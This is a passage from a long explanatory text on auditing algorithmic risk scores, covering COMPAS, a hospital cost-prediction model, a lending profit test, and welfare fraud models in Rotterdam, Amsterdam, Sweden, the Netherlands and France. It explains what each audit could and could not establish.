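| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Others rated high risk | 200 | 160 |
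| Positive predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/400 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

The tool could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 percent by rating 240 of the group's 600 non-reoffenders as high risk. But then only half of the people rated high risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in group A. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

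The base rates in the Broward data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. Any imperfect score with predictive parity would therefore have produced some imbalance in the errors, though not necessarily the imbalance ProPublica found. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, these base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, whereas the actual ratio was 1.9.

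Predictive parity does not make the consequences equal either. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. If the penalty is 10 months longer, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 10 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about two months, more than White defendants who would not reoffend. She treats fairness as a social and ethical question that statistics cannot settle. The proof supports this view because it shows what each choice sacrifices but gives no reason to prefer one.

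The base rates are uncertain. Arrests are only a stand-in for crime, and if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests accurately and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) shows that pretrial datasets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein reports that ProPublica dropped people without two full years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 percent to 45 percent. It affects base rates and predictive values far more than false positive and false negative rates, which are each calculated among people with the same outcome.

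### The effect of age on a secret score

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. With later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender held constant, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than White defendants to get a higher score.

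*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that this result may reflect age and not race. In Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the formula for the violence score multiplies age by a fixed negative weight, so each additional year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker understood the general score to work the same way, and tested this without access to the program. They reasoned that a person with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If age has a constant effect, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line.

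The researchers estimated that the COMPAS general score, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, declines nonlinearly with age. It falls by 0.056 points a year until about age 33, by 0.032 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this effect, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although Rudin and colleagues say it assumed a straight-line effect of age. Bands have a similar weakness, because if Black defendants tend to be younger than White defendants within a band, an effect of age can appear as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, even though everyone could see how the age-only model worked.

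Their reconstruction depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check. They had none of the 12 inputs on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They also found that some people with long criminal records had low scores, but could not tell whether someone had mistyped an entry, the program had miscalculated, or the scores were correct.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe replied that the guide gave only an "informal description" and that appropriate transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker took this to mean that age may indeed have a nonlinear effect, and objected that the guide had printed an equation. The company also said that every agency using the scores already had full access to the variables and the scoring logic. If so, Broward County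 could have checked the formula, though the defendants it scored could not.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe disclosed the basics of its formula, including education and employment, but kept the specific calculations secret. The audit could therefore establish that errors fell unequally but not why. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the dispute over age, points out that such scores only influence decisions. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, so even with the full formula, its error rates would not have shown how many people judges detained because of a score.

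### From a racial gap to its cause in health care

Some American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose who gets them. At the hospital in the 2019 study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Doctors considered whether to enrol those of their patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

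Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients there. They had the insurance claims that went into the model, the scores that came out, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They also knew which quantity the developer had trained the model to predict. This let them trace the problem in four steps:

1. **They compared patients with the same score.** At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of about 26 percent. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.
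2. **They checked the model against its own target.** It predicted future medical costs, and at the same score the two groups' costs were roughly equal. At the median score, they were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White ones.
3. **They compared costs among equally sick patients.** With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The model had learned this difference correctly, and so treated them as needing less help.
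4. **They changed the target.** They trained new models on the hospital's data in the same way, without race as an input. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, the share was 21 percent, and when it predicted active chronic conditions, it was 26.7 percent.

The last step is especially strong evidence because the researchers changed only the target. An auditor who had only the scores and later costs would have stopped at the second step and found the model well calibrated for both groups.

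The study's best-known figure comes from a separate simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the boundary were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase measures how far the scores were from ranking the two groups equally by illness. A retrained model might not achieve the same increase, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only estimate.

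Human review made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

The researchers could not fully explain why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle with transport or time off work, and some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. But tracing the gap to the choice of target was enough to suggest a fix.

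### What the developer did

The researchers contacted the developer only after completing their analysis. The developer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They tested this on existing data, and in 2019 the improvements were still only planned for a future version.

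The developer, UnitedHealth Group subsidiary Optum, publicly disputed the study even though the analysis had held up on Optum's own data. According to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a spokesman said that one health system had used a cost predictor in a way "completely inconsistent with any recommended use of the tool". Obermeyer agreed that the model predicted cost equally well for both groups, but said that everyone in the industry was using it to predict risk.

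This is another example of the problem of many hands. Optum could blame the hospital's use of the score, and the hospital could say that the industry commonly used the product this way. Although the audit did not determine who should have noticed the harm, it weakened these excuses by showing that the model worked as its developer intended and that the harm came from using predicted cost to measure need.

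On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show its Impact Pro algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, as quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. If an audit is viewed as a statistical test, the regulators presumed a violation and required the company to disprove it. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports that Obermeyer has since worked with several state attorneys general.

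The hospital had bought the software and let the researchers use it and the patients' data for research free of charge. A deployer can therefore make a thorough audit of a provider's product possible without the provider's help, if the deployer has the inputs, scores and outcomes and its contract allows it to share them.

### Profit as a test for lenders

Auditors of lending usually compare approval rates or interest rates across groups, but a gap may reflect a real difference in risk. Adjusting for income and other visible factors helps only if the auditor knows everything the lender used, which can include thousands of variables.

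A higher default rate in one group does not necessarily mean that the lender was more generous to it. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true risk of default and approves everyone below 10 percent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2 percent and most in another have a risk of 8 percent, the second group will default about four times as often, even though both groups faced the same limit. An average over all borrowers does not reveal the standard that the lender applied at the margin, a problem statisticians call inframarginality.

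Coots and colleagues use a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed, which compares profits. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so that loans to each group earn about the same after defaults. Suppose it makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each group, and defaulters repay nothing:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults | 4 | 10 |
| Interest rate | 12.5% | 20% |
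| Total repaid | 96 × $1,125 = $108,000 | 90 × $1,200 = $108,000 |
| Return | 8% | 8% |

The lender earns the same return on both groups despite their different default rates. If 12 people in group B default instead of 10, the lender gets back 88 × $1,200 = $105,600, a return of 5.6 percent. It has underestimated the group's risk and charged too little. If only eight default, the return is 10.4 percent and the group has paid too much.

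Real borrowers repay monthly and sometimes early, so Coots and colleagues use the internal rate of return. This is the annual rate *r* at which the repayments, discounted for the time the lender waits for them, add up to the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ repaymentₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here *t* is the time in years since the loan.

The test covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 that the platform's software had approved and priced without human intervention. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore received favourable prices, and women paid too much compared with men.

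### Ruling out other explanations

The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, and its average targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. It also lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. A deliberate choice to accept lower returns on safer loans therefore does not explain the lower returns on loans to these groups.

Black borrowers and men might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues used 125,345 later applications to estimate returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, though the researchers had to assume that people who declined loans would have repaid much like similar people who accepted them.

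That left the possibility that the platform had misjudged risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues could not compare them with actual defaults. Instead, they trained a substitute model on the same variables, which excluded race and gender. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women.

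A substitute can be wrong about the original, as the two conflicting imitations of COMPAS showed earlier. Coots and colleagues had a second check that did not depend on the substitute. Since the platform charged more when it expected more risk, borrowers with the same interest rate should have defaulted about equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Together, the two checks make miscalibration a likely cause, though without the actual scores they cannot show how much of the gap it explains.

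They also cannot show why the model was miscalibrated. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in something the variables do not capture, such as relatives who can help in a bad month, but call this only one of many possibilities. These loans came due during the pandemic, which may have affected groups in ways no lender could have predicted in 2019.

Adding race and gender to the substitute corrected its calibration. Approval rates would then fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, while average interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points. American fair lending law forbids using race or gender this way. Price gaps unrelated to creditworthiness can also count as disparate impact under the same law, but the most direct way to correct them would itself be illegal.

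The results are also somewhat uncertain because the platform had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Lenders are generally not allowed to collect this information for such loans. Errors in these guesses can mix the groups, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones. The test also covers only the price of loans the platform made. If a lender rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, its profits would still look equal across groups.

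Regulators could still use the test widely, since it needs only repayment records and borrowers' demographics. The results would show which lenders to examine more closely, and regulators, unlike Coots and colleagues, might be able to demand the missing risk scores.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

All three audits used records of what happened after real decisions, and those decisions often affect what an auditor can observe. No one knows whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. A defendant in jail has little chance to commit a new offence, so ProPublica excluded time in custody from part of its analysis. A patient who gets extra care may become healthier, which would make a correct score look too high. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

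Querying a model avoids the problem, but it doesn't show whether patients with equal scores are equally sick. To determine that, auditors need evidence about what happened to actual people, and they used such evidence to find the fault in the health care model.

### An accurate model with the wrong objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, object that an audit may approve a system that does the wrong thing well. They argue that an audit that starts after an organisation has settled on an objective can turn a political choice into a technical one and certify it to the public. They call this "bias laundering" and say it can happen even when the auditor is honest. Their main example is the health care model, which accurately predicted cost when the hospital needed to know about illness.

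The example also shows that an audit can catch a bad objective, as Obermeyer and colleagues did because they had a measure of health that was independent of the model's target. The objection therefore applies most strongly to audits that judge a model only by the outcome its developer chose. An audit of COMPAS that takes arrests as the truth has this weakness, whether it reports error rates or calibration, and so does the profit test. A lender that charged everyone ruinous interest could pass that test if its loans were equally profitable across groups.

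More data will not necessarily help a model with the wrong target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health care case and examines how the choice of inputs affects a model that predicts a stand-in for the real outcome. Because police patrol some areas more heavily, an input such as neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest but make the score a worse guide to who commits crimes.

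Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of a consequential system to report who chose the objective, why they thought it represented the real goal, and which alternatives they considered. It should also establish who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and whether people can contest a decision and get it corrected. An auditor would need outside-the-box access to answer most of these questions.

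Even with that access, the auditor may find that the choice was defensible. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable in part, because saving money was one aim of the programme. They could show a hospital that predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs would nearly double the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group and reduce that group's share of all costs from 16.5 to 12.1 percent. Choosing between these targets means deciding what the programme is for, and Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that the people it affects should have a say in that decision before anyone deploys the model.

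## Welfare fraud models opened to inspection

Welfare agencies cannot check everyone they pay, so several European governments use models to choose whom to investigate for fraud or mistakes. The models produce risk scores but do not set benefits. People with high scores may have to hand over bank statements or let investigators into their homes. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, investigators in Rotterdam reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and the city cut or ended some people's benefits over small errors.

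Journalists have examined welfare fraud models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden. In Rotterdam they had the model but not the results of the investigations. In Sweden they worked from the results, without access to the model. Amsterdam gave them several versions of its model and ran their tests on its own data.

### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model that the consultancy Accenture built, and in a typical year it investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' impressions. It combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrected errors left by earlier ones.

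The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years getting access. The city gave them the source code, its own performance evaluations and eventually the model file under freedom-of-information law. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, which the city later confirmed was a mistake. It never disclosed the labels, which record whether each investigation found a breach of the rules.

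The journalists used a form of paired testing. To measure the effect of gender, they made two copies of the training records, marked everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. They also compared the scores of the real men and women, who differ in many ways besides gender. Like the city, they counted the top 10 percent of scores as high risk.

| Comparison | Real records | Copies differing only in this trait |
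|---|---|---|
| Parents' presence in the high-risk group, relative to their share of the records | 1.7 times | 1.09 times (with one child) |
| Women's average score compared with men's | 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Chance of a high-risk score for people who had not met the Dutch language requirement, compared with those who had | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |

Parenthood itself explained only a small part of the parents' high scores. The rest came from traits that often go with it, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other traits, by contrast, partly hid the effect of gender. An auditor who compared only the real groups would have overestimated the effect of parenthood and underestimated that of gender.

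Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model rated 2.22 times as many people high-risk as when they set it to good. Ethnicity was not an input, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

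Some of the invented people were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking inputs and changed the linked inputs together, which avoided outright contradictions. They also repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results.

WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th out of 30,000. Higher numbers mean higher risk, and people above about 27,000 are likely to face an investigation. Changing the man to a woman adds 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, the recent end of a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The resulting single mother ranks 28,717th.

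These positions are approximate because the city did not provide everyone's scores. The journalists instead simulated 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city supplied. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the changes are made, a problem that Shapley values address.

### What Rotterdam's labels recorded

The model was trained on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. When the city chose people at random, it found a breach in only about 21 percent of cases. The training data were not representative because investigators had picked many of these people after anonymous tips or in campaigns against a particular group, such as all the men in one postcode.

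Selecting people this way can create a false pattern. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, in 20 percent of cases. Investigators choose 100 men at random and find 20 breaches. They choose 100 women based on good tips and find 60. A model trained on these 200 cases will rate women as three times as likely as men to break the rules. Nobody outside the city knows whether this happened in Rotterdam, since officials would not disclose how they had selected each person.

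The data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Age was the most influential input in the city's model, and it raised scores most for young people, so those increases were based on very little evidence.

The labels also put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud in the same category. Rotterdam acknowledges that many breaches involve the duty to report small changes in income or living situation immediately, which many recipients do not understand. A model trained on such labels may learn to identify people who struggle with forms and score them as fraud risks. The software also turned any comment in one caseworker field into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

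Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means 50 percent more breaches per check, about 32 in 100 checks would find one. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description seems too harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, but even that gain is modest for a model that uses so much personal information.

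Without the labels, the journalists could not test whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. They showed that gender and language raised people's scores, but they could not measure how often the model was wrong about women or migrants.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, well before the journalists published their findings. According to WIRED, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biasing the results. The city's own tests had also found some groups over-represented, yet a city councillor said in the same year that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city later accepted the journalists' overall findings and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

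### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to avoid faults like these. It screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, a task caseworkers had done before. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

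The city chose a type of model that shows how each input contributes to the score. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and a municipal privacy commission all approved the project. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they replace people with a model.

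The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to reduce the number of inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. The city went ahead. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected people should have a say before deployment. In this case they had a say through the council, but the council had no power to stop the project.

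Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations. More than half of the roughly 3,400 cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of applicants. The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

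| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

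To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applicants who had not merited investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, although nationality was not an input to the model. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often. The city did not try to correct other biases, although the original model had also been 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

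But the correction greatly widened the gap on another measure, the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared relatively worse after the correction. The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematics when it describes such trade-offs as unavoidable. Chouldechova's proof shows that some fairness standards conflict, but it does not show that every improvement on one makes another worse.

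### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny.

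Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess of flags but not the reversal. More than half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious, so the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a rate 22 percent higher would mean about 98 of the 800 women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

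The two accounts also differ on the design of the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker also reviewed every application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, nobody examined the applications the model let through, and the city could not know how many of them were faulty.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that an algorithm with an "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who in the city's own test had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

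Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. This protected the applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's results. The city could not reproduce how it had originally divided the data into training and test cases, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation. A stored list of the cases in each set would have solved at least the first problem.

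### Swedish outcomes without the model

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming an allowance for staying home with a sick child. From 2021 onwards, it refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for information, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. It once told the journalists that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential.

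They instead got data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. It had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment, and it released the data behind that report. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

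The journalists used the random cases to measure how often different groups make mistakes on their applications, and compared that with the groups the model selected. Women did not make more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. A woman who had made no mistake was more than 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as a man who had made none. However, the random sample is fairly small. If about a fifth of applications contained a mistake, the analysis could have missed a difference of up to 5 percentage points between men's and women's error rates.

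The evidence about people with a foreign background was more mixed. The model selected them almost 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish background, and those without mistakes were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. But among the people the model selected, investigators found mistakes 1.2 times as often in those with a foreign background. A government that cares mainly about the success rate of its checks could defend those selections. It could not defend the selection of women in the same way, because the model was slightly less accurate for them than for men.

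The agency replied that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But it had written its own equal treatment test, which a model passes if no group's share of the selected people doubles, halves or shifts by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that this would allow a model to select nearly four times as many women as men. In the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed this step, because their share had halved, and they passed the next one.

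The journalists could not find out which inputs caused the disparities, because they had no code and no list of variables. They also could not combine traits, for example to study women with a foreign background. The evidence in the three cases compares as follows:

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Complete file | Several versions | Withheld |
| Results of checks | Withheld | Totals for each group | Individual results from 2017 |
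| What the journalists established | Which traits raised a person's score | How errors shifted after a correction | Which groups faced wrongful checks |
| What remained unknown | How errors differed between groups | Why the bias reversed | What in the model caused the disparities |

IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article. In September the agency told IMY that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the processing had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

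A spokesperson told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, that the agency had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that the agency now receives absence data from employers. The withdrawal protected future claimants from the model, but people who had faced wrongful checks got no ruling. In April 2026 the national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), concluded that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in official decisions was ineffective. It examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, and found that they mostly reacted to events and did too little to identify risks beforehand.

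### A system that a court could not verify

The Dutch government also refused to open a fraud detection system, and lost in court as a result. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined up to 17 categories of government data on residents to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several organisations, including the privacy group Privacy First, sued the state and described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning. The state replied that SyRI only used a simple decision tree to compare existing files.

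The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct, because the state had not disclosed the risk model, its indicators, or anything else the court could check objectively. The state said it withheld this information because people might adapt their behaviour. The judges called withholding it "a deliberate choice". They assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

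A risk report could stay in a register for two years without the person knowing, and police and prosecutors could ask to be told about it. The court also held that this significantly affects someone's private life even if no investigation follows. Its reasoning conflicts with the Swedish agency's claim that selection does no harm as long as a human makes the final decision.

The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Privacy First notes that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. As with the Houston teachers' scores, nobody established that the system was inaccurate or had flagged a particular person wrongly. Residents of the areas where the government had used SyRI never learned how it worked.

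### Harm from more than a model

The Dutch childcare benefits affair did far more damage than any of these systems. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. The tax authority had used a machine-learning model to select some parents for checks. The Dutch data protection authority criticised it for using information on whether someone was a Dutch national. Braun and colleagues note that it is still unclear how large a role the model played.

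A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, spread the blame much more widely. Parliament had passed a law that left little room for exceptions in cases of hardship. The tax authority read it as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance if they could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion of organised fraud.

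The selection model influenced who was checked, but the law and the officials largely determined what happened next. Under the same rules, the tax authority would still have ruined families if the model had been unbiased, though different ones. Proportionate repayments would not have stopped the biased model from exposing migrants to unfair checks, but a missing €100 would have cost them only €100. An audit of the model alone would have missed the main reason the harm was so severe.

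DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, discriminated using a profile that anyone could read. Students who live away from their parents get a higher grant, and until 2023 DUO selected some of them for checks based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students and those living near their parents received higher risk scores. In 2024 the consultancy PwC concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The education minister apologised, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students.

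A rule with three inputs is easy to understand if outsiders can see it. But DUO's files did not record students' origins, so nobody could detect the disparity from the rule or the agency's own data. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used another crude tool, a spreadsheet called the fraudescorekaart, for two decades before journalists reconstructed its calculations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Readable models, which Rudin prefers, are easier to challenge, but somebody still has to obtain the rule and compare its results across groups.

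### A new model for an old decision in France

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores claimants to help choose whom to check. A coalition led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net has challenged the practice before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more organisations joined in January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal CNAF study from 2025 found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. The agency had earlier told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

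On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the source code of its current model, which it had previously refused to release. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of that code in court, according to a brief by La Quadrature du Net (2026). In its account of its 2025 checks, which detected €508.8 million in fraud, the agency presents the new model as more transparent.

The CNAF began using the published model in January 2026, but the contested decision dates from when it used a model from 2018. La Quadrature du Net (2026) requested the older version on 28 January and had received no reply when it filed its next brief. Source code for a replacement model can show how the agency selects claimants now, but not why it selected someone under the old model.

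Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained documents showing that Denmark's welfare agency was building models that profile recipients by nationality, among other traits. The agency had increased the number of state databases it could use from three to nine. The documents show what information the profiling uses, but not how often it leads to wrongful checks.

### How these cases came to light

The paired tests in Rotterdam are strong evidence of which traits changed the model's scores. The journalists' explanation of why the model had learned to treat young people as risky is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Testing it would have required retraining the model on representative data, much as Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on a different target.

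It is even harder to establish why an agency gave up its model. Rotterdam suspended its system two years before the 2023 reporting that, according to the Pulitzer Center's article, forced it to do so. In Sweden, the article prompted an inspection, during which the agency withdrew its model. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed, though the agency gave other reasons and IMY made no finding.

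These models are also not a representative sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, and chose Rotterdam because it was the only city willing to share its model's code, not because the model was especially novel. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that even there, key information reached the reporters by accident. Amsterdam cooperated readily, and the journalists soon concluded that this was because it had worked hard to make its model fair.

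These cases cannot show what share of welfare models discriminate, because the inspected models may be better or worse than the rest. Agencies that open their models may be more careful than those that refuse, but journalists also pursue systems they already suspect and rarely report on models that work well.

Amsterdam left out protected traits, consulted experts, tested for bias and corrected the bias it found against foreign nationals, and its pilot still failed, so these safeguards do not guarantee a fair model. One failure does not show that success is impossible. Estimating how common faulty models are would require inspecting a random sample of agencies, including those that refuse access, and journalists cannot force them to comply.

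## Whether audit duties change what organisations do

Legislators can require everyone who uses a certain kind of model to have it audited. New York City did this for hiring tools in 2023, and several groups of researchers have examined the results. American lenders have long worked under a different arrangement, in which government examiners visit them routinely.

### New York City's hiring law

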